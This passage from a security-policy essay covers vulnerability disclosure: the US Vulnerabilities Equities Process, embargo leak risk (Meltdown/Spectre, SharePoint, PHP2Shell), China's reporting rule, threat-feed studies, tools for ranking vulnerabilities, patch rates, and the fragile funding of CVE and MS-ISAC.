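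1. The NSA sends the VEP's secretariat a description of the flaw and recommends disclosing or withholding it. (The NSA also runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.)
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board, which include the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
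3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA has seven business days to do so. If the board withholds it, members reconsider a year later, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favors disclosing a flaw unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it. The criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The review board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement, whether agencies could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would reveal a source or method. It also considers relations with companies and foreign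 governments.

Some flaws never go through this review. An agency that buys a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, or receives one from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, only has to report the exemption to the board's chair.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 charter came out, defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that they can expose "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The warning in the earlier example may well depend on such a flaw, since the agency needed a way into the hackers' server.

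The public figures are too limited to show how often the government discloses the flaws it knows about. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), reports 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. It omits the number of flaws the board withheld. ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 now have a patch because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The law requires such figures back to 2018, but ODNI had published no other appendix when Zero Day reported on this one in early 2025.

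Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but nobody outside the government can check that figure without the number of reviews. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new cases, the board withheld about three. The ten releases from earlier years would then equal about three years of withheld flaws. That is possible, because withheld flaws can accumulate over many years.

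Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risks. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble finding out which other products contain its code. The NSA would have the same trouble with Tarn, and could easily conclude that few important systems use the library without knowing that water utilities depend on PumpView. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out that an administration could reverse the preference for disclosure, because most of the process is policy rather than law.

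AI makes both the yearly reviews and the small number of cases look out of date. In 2017, RAND researchers found that the flaws in one set had generally stayed useful for seven years or more, until a disclosure or a new software version made them useless. If Anthropic is right that other models will increasingly find the same bugs, an attacker is more likely to learn of a withheld flaw within a year. The one-day review starts only after the government learns of an attack.

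The board might also face far more cases. OpenAI's run on Linux validated 948 flaws, about 24 times as many as the VEP disclosed in fiscal 2023. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, relayed reports in 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos. If the NSA ran such a model at that scale, agencies could hardly debate each flaw within five days. It would be safer to disclose by default and require an agency to give a specific reason for each flaw it wants to keep secret.

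### Assessments of AI models

Governments now also assess how well AI models find and exploit flaws, and they publish at least some of this work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that two government AI institutes had published evaluations of frontier models within about four weeks, including the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos. It also warned that these early cases were determining who gets advance notice of such findings, mostly without input from people who run disclosure programs.

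Intelligence agencies may learn more than the public institutes do, because they can test a model against secret targets and techniques. Their reports could then be classified at the same level as those secrets, just as the briefing took on the classification of the hackers' server. A water utility doesn't need to know the targets, but it does need to know whether models can now turn a new patch into a working attack within hours, because that determines how quickly it has to update PumpView. An agency could publish that conclusion and send the individual flaws to the companies that can fix them, while keeping its targets and techniques classified.

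## Embargoes and leaks

An embargo is also a form of secrecy, but it is meant to end within weeks. Deciding whom to tell is hard. The volunteers who maintain Tarn, the image library, have to know about its flaw because they write the patch. If the makers of PumpView and other consoles know too, they can have an update ready on publication day. But each group that knows could leak the flaw through a careless employee, a break-in, or a patch that goes online too early.

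### How the risk grows

Suppose that each of n parties has the same probability p of leaking before publication, and that one party's leak has no bearing on another's. The probability that the secret holds is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each party independently has a 1% chance of leaking, an embargo holds about 90% of the time with 10 parties and 37% of the time with 100. For an embargo among 100 parties to hold 90% of the time, each party's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.1%.

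The risk of a leak also grows with the time each party knows the secret. Suppose each party has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any week. If 100 parties know for ten weeks, the chance that nothing leaks is again 37%. But if ten parties know from the start and the other 90 hear only in the last week, it is 83%. Telling people late can therefore be a good alternative to leaving them out, as long as a week is enough for them to prepare.

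The assumption of independence is doubtful. Parties often share a chat channel or case platform, so a single break-in there can expose the flaw. If such a break-in were the only danger and had a 1% probability, the secret would hold 99% of the time with any number of parties, and the formula would be far too pessimistic. The formula may also be too optimistic, because a leak is harder to trace in a group of 100, so each member may take less care, and a party that hears rumors may decide there is no longer any point in waiting.

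The formula also leaves out attackers who find the flaw themselves. If there is a 30% chance of that during the embargo, the chance that the flaw stays secret is 63% with 10 parties and 26% with 100, and it can't exceed 70% even if no party leaks.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, could let one program read another's data. The companies planned to make them public on January 9, 2018.

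Operating systems needed large changes, and because Linux developers work in public, the secret came out largely through the work of fixing the flaws. Outsiders noticed how urgently the developers were making one change, and in late December an AMD engineer gave a strong hint about the flaw by explaining on a public mailing list why AMD's chips didn't need the change. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on January 2. The companies disclosed the flaws the next day, after seven months of secrecy and six days earlier than planned.

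Many organizations that needed to prepare got no advance warning. Intel told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government before the flaws became public. CERT/CC also learned of them from the public disclosure. Its first advisory recommended replacing the processors, but it soon changed this to installing updates. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system could start work only after the disclosure.

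The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers about the flaws early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Security experts worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws that way, but nobody has shown that it did.

Two other teams, at Graz University of Technology and Cyberus Technology, had meanwhile found Meltdown independently. So rediscovery was a problem before AI models could find flaws.

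### The SharePoint attacks

In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft software that organizations use to store and share documents, and Microsoft received the details. Microsoft released patches on July 8, but it later reported that attackers had tried to exploit the flaws as early as July 7. The patches were also incomplete. Attackers got around them, and Microsoft had to issue emergency updates later that month. It attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

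Bloomberg reported in July that Microsoft was investigating whether details of the flaws had leaked through its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies advance information about patches so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, said members of the program had received notices about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7.

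In August Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese members, who would instead get a written description when the patch came out. Microsoft did not announce that it had found a leak, and the attackers may have discovered the flaws themselves, so only the early attacks are established. Suspecting a leak was still reasonable, because Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The new limits also delay protection for the customers of honest Chinese security companies.

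### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds its development, noticed signs of a memory problem. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team couldn't agree on how to fix it. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the problem, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

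On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Researchers named this flaw and a related one PHP2Shell.

The PHP project releases source code, but most people get PHP from a Linux distribution, a prebuilt software image or a hosting company, all of which needed time to prepare. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the team also told firewall companies so that they could help protect sites that didn't update right away. Nils Adermann, a foundation board member, said that close to 100 vendors were eventually under the embargo (quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes, 2026).

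The foundation planned to release the fixes on October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes a forum post that also gave the type of flaw and the affected versions. The European Union's CERT and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to get ready, and the PHP team moved the release to 14:00 UTC on October 21.

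Two more disclosures followed. Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation believes the video sped up other people's work on exploits, according to Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Then the software company Chainguard published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on release day, more than six hours early, which let anyone study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

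Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision. He wrote that one of the original researchers had told the company on October 16 that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. He also pointed to the leaks and to other vendors' reports that attacks had begun. Adermann replied that those vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Barnes sided with the foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so probing can't be enough to end an embargo.

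Lorenc's best argument, that Chainguard found the flaw easily, was a reason for everyone to release sooner. One company acting alone left the others' users exposed. Under Vultron, CERT/CC's protocol for cases with many parties, the embargo should have ended for everyone once the public knew about the flaws. The foundation couldn't easily end it on October 20 because distributors were still packaging the fix.

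Lorenc added that Chainguard now works through hundreds of disclosures a day. If 200 of those were new embargoes and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking through Chainguard, the company would leak one about every five days.

### What attackers did with PHP2Shell

Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) date the first attempts to October 17. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that the security company's decoy servers recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. Those decoys can't be exploited, so they show only that somebody tried. The foundation found no working exploit in circulation by the time of the release.

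The forum post can't have prompted attempts made three days earlier. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Chainguard's experience makes independent discovery plausible, but neither explanation is established.

The monitoring company GreyNoise had seen 209,276 exploitation attempts by October 28, according to its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Only two succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable test systems, both from the same address. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a more successful attack on October 25, which took full control of 25 servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated environment. The security firm Dream, which uncovered the attack, suspects a group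 linked to China that used AI tools.

This was much less damage than many people had feared, and hundreds of websites had gone offline as a precaution. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of known victims doesn't prove that it did, because the precautions may be one reason the number is low. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and gave the biggest hosts time to patch, but he notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. The same leak could have done much more damage if they had been easier to exploit.

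The embargo did little to protect neglected servers. One analysis that Greig cites found about 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get regular updates.

A related flaw became public on October 23, before it had a patch. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the fix was still pending on November 19. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that this flaw was minor in comparison and that a workaround in the earlier advisory already covered it. Publishing before a patch exists is less dangerous when users have another way to protect themselves.

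### China's 48-hour rule

Sometimes the law requires a company under embargo to tell a government about the flaw. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The same rules restrict publication before a patch exists and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The European Union's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

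*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry shares the Chinese reports with China's national CERT. According to the study, the CERT's partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

That is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can get early access to reported flaws, but it doesn't show that hackers have used any particular flaw. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days, but other explanations fit the trend.

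The Chinese government has also punished a company for following ordinary coordinated disclosure. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because the business hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

If a Chinese company makes a console that contains Tarn, telling the company about the flaw may therefore mean telling the Chinese state before a patch exists. Leaving the company out would keep the flaw from the state for longer, but the water utilities that use its console would have no update on publication day. A possible compromise is to tell the company in the last 48 hours before publication, if the fix is simple enough to ship that quickly.

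### Stores of unpatched flaws

Any organization that collects reports of unpatched flaws becomes a target. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged user's password to read its private bug tracker. The intruder had access to reports of 53 severe vulnerabilities, ten of which were still unfixed at the time of the break-in. Mozilla believed the intruder used at least one of those ten to attack Firefox users.

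Government agencies are vulnerable too. On January 23, 2024, attackers broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool through flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against those flaws on January 19. The tool held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, which attackers could use in much the same way as a list of unpatched software flaws. The data was encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that any had been taken, but it warned plants that unauthorized access was possible. CISA still held the data even though Congress had let the chemical security program expire six months earlier.

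Suppose 1,000 organizations each hold one unpatched flaw and each has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. On average, ten flaws leak. If one clearinghouse holds all 1,000 and has the same 1% chance, the average is still ten, but a break-in leaks all 1,000 at once. Maintainers can rush out ten patches much more easily than 1,000. The chance of a break-in would probably also rise above 1%, because attackers would put far more effort into reaching a store of 1,000 flaws. A clearinghouse would therefore need much better security than its members to avoid making leaks more harmful overall.

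### Faster attacks and shorter deadlines

Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even the finished program built from it, into a working attack much faster than before. The break-in that Dream uncovered came four days after the PHP patches, although the attackers may have started work earlier. GreyNoise saw no successful attack on its test systems for a week, so AI hadn't made a difficult flaw easy for everyone to exploit.

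Some finders wait before publishing technical details so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero's policy, for example, allows 30 days. If skilled attackers can work out the details from the patch in only four days, the delay is less useful, and it matters more that vendors whose products share a flaw release their fixes together.

It is less clear that AI justifies shorter deadlines before a patch exists. The PHP team needed 71 days to release a patch after Calif's report, even with people working on it full time and eventually through weekends. CERT/CC's usual 45-day deadline would have passed on September 25. The 30-day deadline that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws starting in January would have passed on September 10, though its exception for flaws that can't be fixed quickly might well have applied.

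Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of finding such a flaw on their own each week. Over another six weeks, they have about a 26% chance of finding it, whereas publishing without a patch reveals it to all of them immediately. Waiting is better if the maintainers are making progress and users have no workaround. But the PHP team left the problem unfixed for about two years when nobody outside was pressing for a fix. A deadline is most useful against that kind of delay, so it makes sense to set a short one and extend it for maintainers who are clearly working on a patch.

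Users could also prepare better if they knew the release date in advance. But Chainguard found the PHP flaw the same night it heard that something was coming, and attackers can use similar models. A public warning a week ahead would give attackers a week to search. A day's notice, roughly what PHP users got because of the leak, is probably safer, though it may not be enough for a small water utility with nobody on call.

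## What recipients can use and what they fix first

Even a timely warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. The water utility has to decide whether it trusts an indicator enough to block it, and whether to fix a vulnerability this week or after several hundred others.

### Comparing threat feeds

A threat feed is a stream of indicators. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file signatures between December 2017 and July 2018. The sources included public blacklists, a paid aggregator and an exchange that Facebook ran for hundreds of companies.

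The feeds had little overlap. Of the addresses that scan the internet for weak machines, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did 88% of those that try to guess passwords and over 97% of the other types. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

Low overlap could mean each feed covers different attackers, in which case a defender should combine several. It could also mean the feeds miss most attacks even when combined. To find out, Li and colleagues used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records whoever tries to contact them. In three months it detected about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds together listed 1.7% of them, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. Most feeds took a median of one to three days to list an address after the telescope first detected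 it, by which time an attacker may have moved on.

Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses, so the team measured accuracy by looking for obvious mistakes. Of the 47 feeds, 33 listed addresses that weren't reachable on the internet at the time, and 21 listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox. These entries were a small share of most feeds, but they make automatic blocking risky.

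Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market segment where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both listed an indicator, the slower vendor was on average more than a month behind, although this is based on only 44 cases. Four large free feeds contained less than 1% of the paid indicators.

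Over five months, 13% of the smaller vendor's indicators also appeared in the larger vendor's feed. If the two vendors found indicators independently, the larger one caught about 13% of the indicators that could be found. The true figure could well be higher, because the vendors probably watch different customers' networks.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. The interviewees didn't seem very worried about missed attacks, and they preferred small, carefully selected feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time. One team leader at an oil and gas company said other companies in the industry often supplied information earlier than the paid providers. That is only one person's experience, but it is a point in favor of ISACs.

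Later studies found more mixed results. Jin, Kim and colleagues (*Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, 2024) analyzed about 6 million machine-readable records from ten public sources. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links against dozens of security products. File signatures arrived much later, which is a serious problem if 54% of malware samples are active for only a day, as an earlier study they cite found. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that a recipient's software could use to detect the attack. Participants in AIS complained of similar problems.

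In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared information about COVID-related attacks. The group mostly republished what the security industry already had. Its automated check against VirusTotal kept false alarms low but also rejected many of the domains that members submitted. At most 3.6% of the resulting blocklist was related to COVID. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4% of the whole list but only 25.1% of the COVID-related part, so the check was filtering out the group's most original contribution.

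These studies measured what the feeds contained, not how many attacks the feeds stopped. A feed that lists 2% of attackers could still be worth having if it blocks one break-in at a water plant. But a recipient can't assume from an empty search result that nobody has broken in.

### Four tools for ranking vulnerabilities

Besides CVSS severity scores and CISA's KEV catalog of exploited flaws, defenders mainly use two public tools to rank vulnerabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action.

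| Tool | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How an attack works and what damage it does | Score from 0 to 10 | Says little about whether anyone will attack |
| KEV catalog | Evidence of attacks | Listed or not listed | Incomplete, and lists a flaw only after attacks begin |
| EPSS | Vendor, age, description, CVSS answers, online mentions, public attack code | Probability of attack in the next 30 days, updated daily | Ignores the damage and the recipient's own systems |
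| SSVC (CISA's version) | Evidence of attacks, ease of automation, control gained, harm to the organization and the public | One of four actions | Requires local judgment and gives many flaws the same label |

CVSS is only somewhat better than chance at identifying the flaws that attackers use. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS and which sells its own ranking model, estimates that 14.4% of published flaws score 9 or higher. Fixing all of them would cover 40.4% of the flaws that attackers use, whereas fixing the same number at random would cover 14.4%. Attackers use 9.5% of the flaws that score 9 or higher.

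Many flaws also share the same CVSS score. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) considers a team with time for only the top 5% of 38,368 flaws from 2025, or 1,919. Only 241 scored above 9.8, so the team would have had to choose the other 1,678 from a larger group that all scored exactly 9.8.

**EPSS** did better in that test. Martinuz and Ceravolo used the scores from 30 days after each flaw's publication and checked which flaws CISA added to the KEV catalog over the next 180 days. Of the 40 flaws added, EPSS had ranked 16 in its top 5% and CVSS had ranked five, while a random 5% would have included about two. Some flaws had tied CVSS scores, but no way of breaking the ties would have put more than nine in the CVSS top 5%. For the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 flaws and EPSS caught three, which is too few to show which is better.

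Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports much better results for EPSS. Fixing every flaw with a probability of at least 10% covered 80% of the exploited flaws, and attackers used half of the flaws on the list. The results probably differ partly because Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that were already in the catalog. EPSS counts public attack code and online mentions, so it should be better at recognizing a flaw that attackers are already using than at predicting the next one. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month. CISA listed it in March.

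*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is more critical, finding that fewer than 20% of the KEV flaws it studied had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before CISA listed them. A 50% threshold seems too strict. Attackers exploited about 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026), so even a 10% chance of an attack within a month is a good reason to patch. These tests also predate the version of EPSS released in June 2026, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes as a 23% improvement.

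**CISA's KEV catalog** gives the clearest reason to act, but it misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports attacks on those machines using 61 of the flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. CISA's catalog included only 12 of the 61. Two of the missing flaws were in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and attackers had used them to steal login details and install cryptocurrency miners. VulnCheck maintains a competing catalog, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

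**SSVC** is harder to test because it recommends actions instead of predicting attacks. CISA's four labels run from "Track" (fix the flaw on the normal schedule) through "Track*" and "Attend" to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). When Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth scoring system to 600 Microsoft flaws, the systems agreed very little. They also put so many flaws in the same few groups that a team would still have to choose which of those flaws to fix first.

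SSVC is most useful for a flaw like the one in PumpView. The flaw's CVSS score may be only 7.8, below a cutoff of 9. EPSS may well give a niche product a low probability, and CISA won't list the flaw until somebody attacks it. SSVC requires the utility to consider what would happen to the town's water. But someone at the utility has to make that judgment, and the utility may have no security staff.

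### A filter applied to 10,000 flaws

Suppose researchers publish 10,000 new flaws and attackers will eventually exploit 100 of them. A filter selects 800 flaws, including 80 of those 100. The other 720 it selects (90%) are false alarms, and it misses 20 flaws that attackers will exploit.

This is much better than having no filter, since fixing 800 flaws at random would catch only eight of the 100. But the 20 missed flaws are very hard to find, because they are only one in 460 of the 9,200 that the filter rejected. A team that wants to catch all of them has to fix nearly all 10,000 flaws.

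Now suppose AI doubles the number of published flaws to 20,000, but attackers still exploit only 100. If the filter makes mistakes at the same rate, it still catches 80 of those but also raises about 1,447 false alarms. The team then has to fix about 1,527 flaws instead of 800 to get the same protection, and attackers exploit only about 5% of them.

Disclosures may be rising faster than the number of flaws attackers are likely to use. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a report that disclosures had risen sharply while the number of flaws with confirmed attacks or an estimated probability of exploitation (EPSS) above 10% stayed largely flat. Google's later count, however, did find more exploited flaws. Severity scores also filter out less than they used to. According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organizations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July,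 five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A company that promised to fix everything rated "high" or above now has far more work than it expected.

### How often attackers use AI-found flaws

In July 2026, Garrity reported that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%. He combined his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then checked the combined list against VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws. VulnCheck had seen four of the 14 attacked on its own decoys.

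Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are about as likely to be exploited as any others, because the overall figure for the period was 1.4%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1.4% divides all the flaws newly listed as exploited, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in those six months. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full report, shows that 30% of the newly listed flaws had been public for more than a year. Most of the AI-found flaws were presumably newer, so attackers may be using them somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could also easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

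The exploitation rate for AI-found flaws will also rise as evidence comes in. For flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack was 80 days, and 61% took more than a month. Even if evidence had emerged for only half of the attacks that will eventually happen, the final rate would be about 2.6%, and more than 97% of AI-found flaws would still be unexploited.

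A more serious objection is that attackers have AI too. Garrity's 1,061 flaws are ones that researchers found with AI and then disclosed, so they exclude any that a criminal group found with a model and kept secret. When someone notices attacks that use such a flaw, its CVE record probably won't mention AI. Attackers could therefore be using AI heavily despite the low rate in Garrity's data.

His other figures don't show a surge before July. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in his figures for 2025 and 2024. The share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. But the median time to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80, and the most capable models were not yet widely available. It would be a mistake to plan for next year as if the rate will stay near 1%.

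### How fast organizations patch

Even a flaw that attackers are known to be using often goes unfixed. Tenable (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, even though a listing there marks a flaw as one to fix first. In a survey that Koscinski and colleagues cite, 67% of more than 600 security professionals felt they didn't have time to deal with all their vulnerabilities.

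US federal agencies have had deadlines for fixing KEV flaws since 2021. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, they had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late. Verizon's figures cover organizations in general, so they don't show how often agencies met those deadlines.

CISA's June directive replaces a simple list with four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix flaws with the most dangerous combinations within three days. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker broke in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching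 rules by December 7, 2026, so there are no results yet.

The 10,000-flaw example shows when better information doesn't help. Suppose a team can fix only 300 of the 800 selected flaws before attacks begin and can't rank them further. It will fix about 30 of the 100 that matter. A filter that catches 90 of those 100 instead of 80, with the same 10% precision, lengthens the list to 900, and the team still fixes about 30. If the filter still caught 80 but its precision doubled to 20%, the list would shrink to 400 and the team would fix about 60. Doubling the number of flaws the team can fix would also raise the total to about 60.

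A small utility may be limited by having one employee who can restart the console only when the pumps are idle. A better ranking can help that employee choose to start with PumpView, but after that the utility needs more hours or easier updates. Old flaws show this most clearly. Cyentia found that 38% of attempted attacks targeted vulnerabilities that had been public for more than ten years.

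## Funding and legal protection that can lapse

NIST's work on the National Vulnerability Database almost stopped in 2024 because one contract ran out. Other services used worldwide also depend on a single contract, one agency's budget or a law with an expiry date. Since the start of 2025, several have ended or nearly ended.

### The CVE contract

On April 15, 2025, in a letter that soon leaked, MITRE warned the CVE Program's board that its contract to run the program would expire the next day. CISA, which pays for the program, extended the contract that night for 11 months, until March 2026. CISA later attributed the near-lapse to contract administration, not a lack of money.

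An interruption would have left the existing records intact. CNAs write most of the new ones, and many had already reserved identifiers for the months ahead. But they publish through systems that MITRE runs, and MITRE also issues identifiers for products that no other CNA covers. VulnCheck, itself a CNA, reserved 1,000 identifiers as a precaution, enough to cover about a week of new flaws worldwide at that year's pace.

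The program survived the March 2026 date with the same operator and sponsor. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill. That would make it harder for a future administration to drop the program, but it wouldn't guarantee funding, because Congress usually creates a program in one bill and funds it in another. The change would also tie the list more closely to one government, which worries many who have proposed alternatives.

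### Three alternatives

The day after MITRE's warning, several members of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they had been planning for a year. They want it to take over the program so that the list no longer depends on one sponsor. In September 2025 CISA argued against private control, partly because of conflicts of interest. The concern is fair because the companies best able to fund a foundation also make the products whose flaws it would list. But CISA's contract had come within a day of expiring, so government control isn't obviously safer.

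ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, soon after the scare, though an EU directive had required it since 2022. The database assigns its own identifiers to flaws and lists the CVE identifiers next to them. Much of its content comes from CVE records, so it would be a poor substitute if those records stopped. ENISA has also sought a bigger role in the CVE Program, which suggests that it wants to share control of the CVE list rather than replace it.

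The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which Luxembourg's incident response center CIRCL started in April 2025, is a more radical change. Each participating organization gets a number and can then issue identifiers without asking anybody. An organization with the number 7 could identify the flaw in the image library Tarn as GCVE-7-2026-0001. Existing CVE identifiers get the number 0, so CVE-2026-1234 becomes GCVE-0-2026-1234. GCVE doesn't depend on anyone renewing a central contract. However, two organizations can easily give the same flaw different identifiers, which is the problem CVE began in 1999 to solve, and GCVE has no central authority to stop them.

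Several databases are safer than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of three databases has a 5% chance of an interruption this year. If the interruptions are independent, all three fail together about once in 8,000 years. If two of them copy their records from the third, a lapsed contract at the third leaves all three without new records, and the chance of losing all three this year is still 5%.

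### The end of OSVDB

The Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB), which volunteers opened to the public in 2004, didn't need a government contract. It eventually held more than 100,000 entries, including many flaws that CVE had missed. It had many users but very few contributors, and its maintainers complained that security companies were copying the data for commercial use without paying.

The maintainers of OSVDB, a free vulnerability database, closed it for good in April 2016. The security blogger Jericho, who had helped to run it, wrote that the industry hadn't been willing to support the project. A company continued to sell a database that had grown out of the same work, so large customers still had a source, but a small water utility that relied on the free one would have lost it.

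OSVDB was politically independent, but it depended on the unpaid time of a few people, which can run out with less warning than a federal contract. The CVE Foundation would have to solve the same free-riding problem. A foundation funded by several large governments and companies, each committed for years at a time, would probably be safer than OSVDB or the present arrangement.

### The Multi-State ISAC

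The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, operates the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, many of which run water systems, hospitals and schools. Federal money let MS-ISAC offer free membership, and it had more than 18,000 members by 2025.

In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million a year from its support for the center's ISACs. It let the remaining agreement end on September 30, and the MS-ISAC moved to paid membership the next day. CISA offered local governments its own free scanning and advice instead. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also barred states from spending that year's federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC services, which closed off one way to pay the fee.

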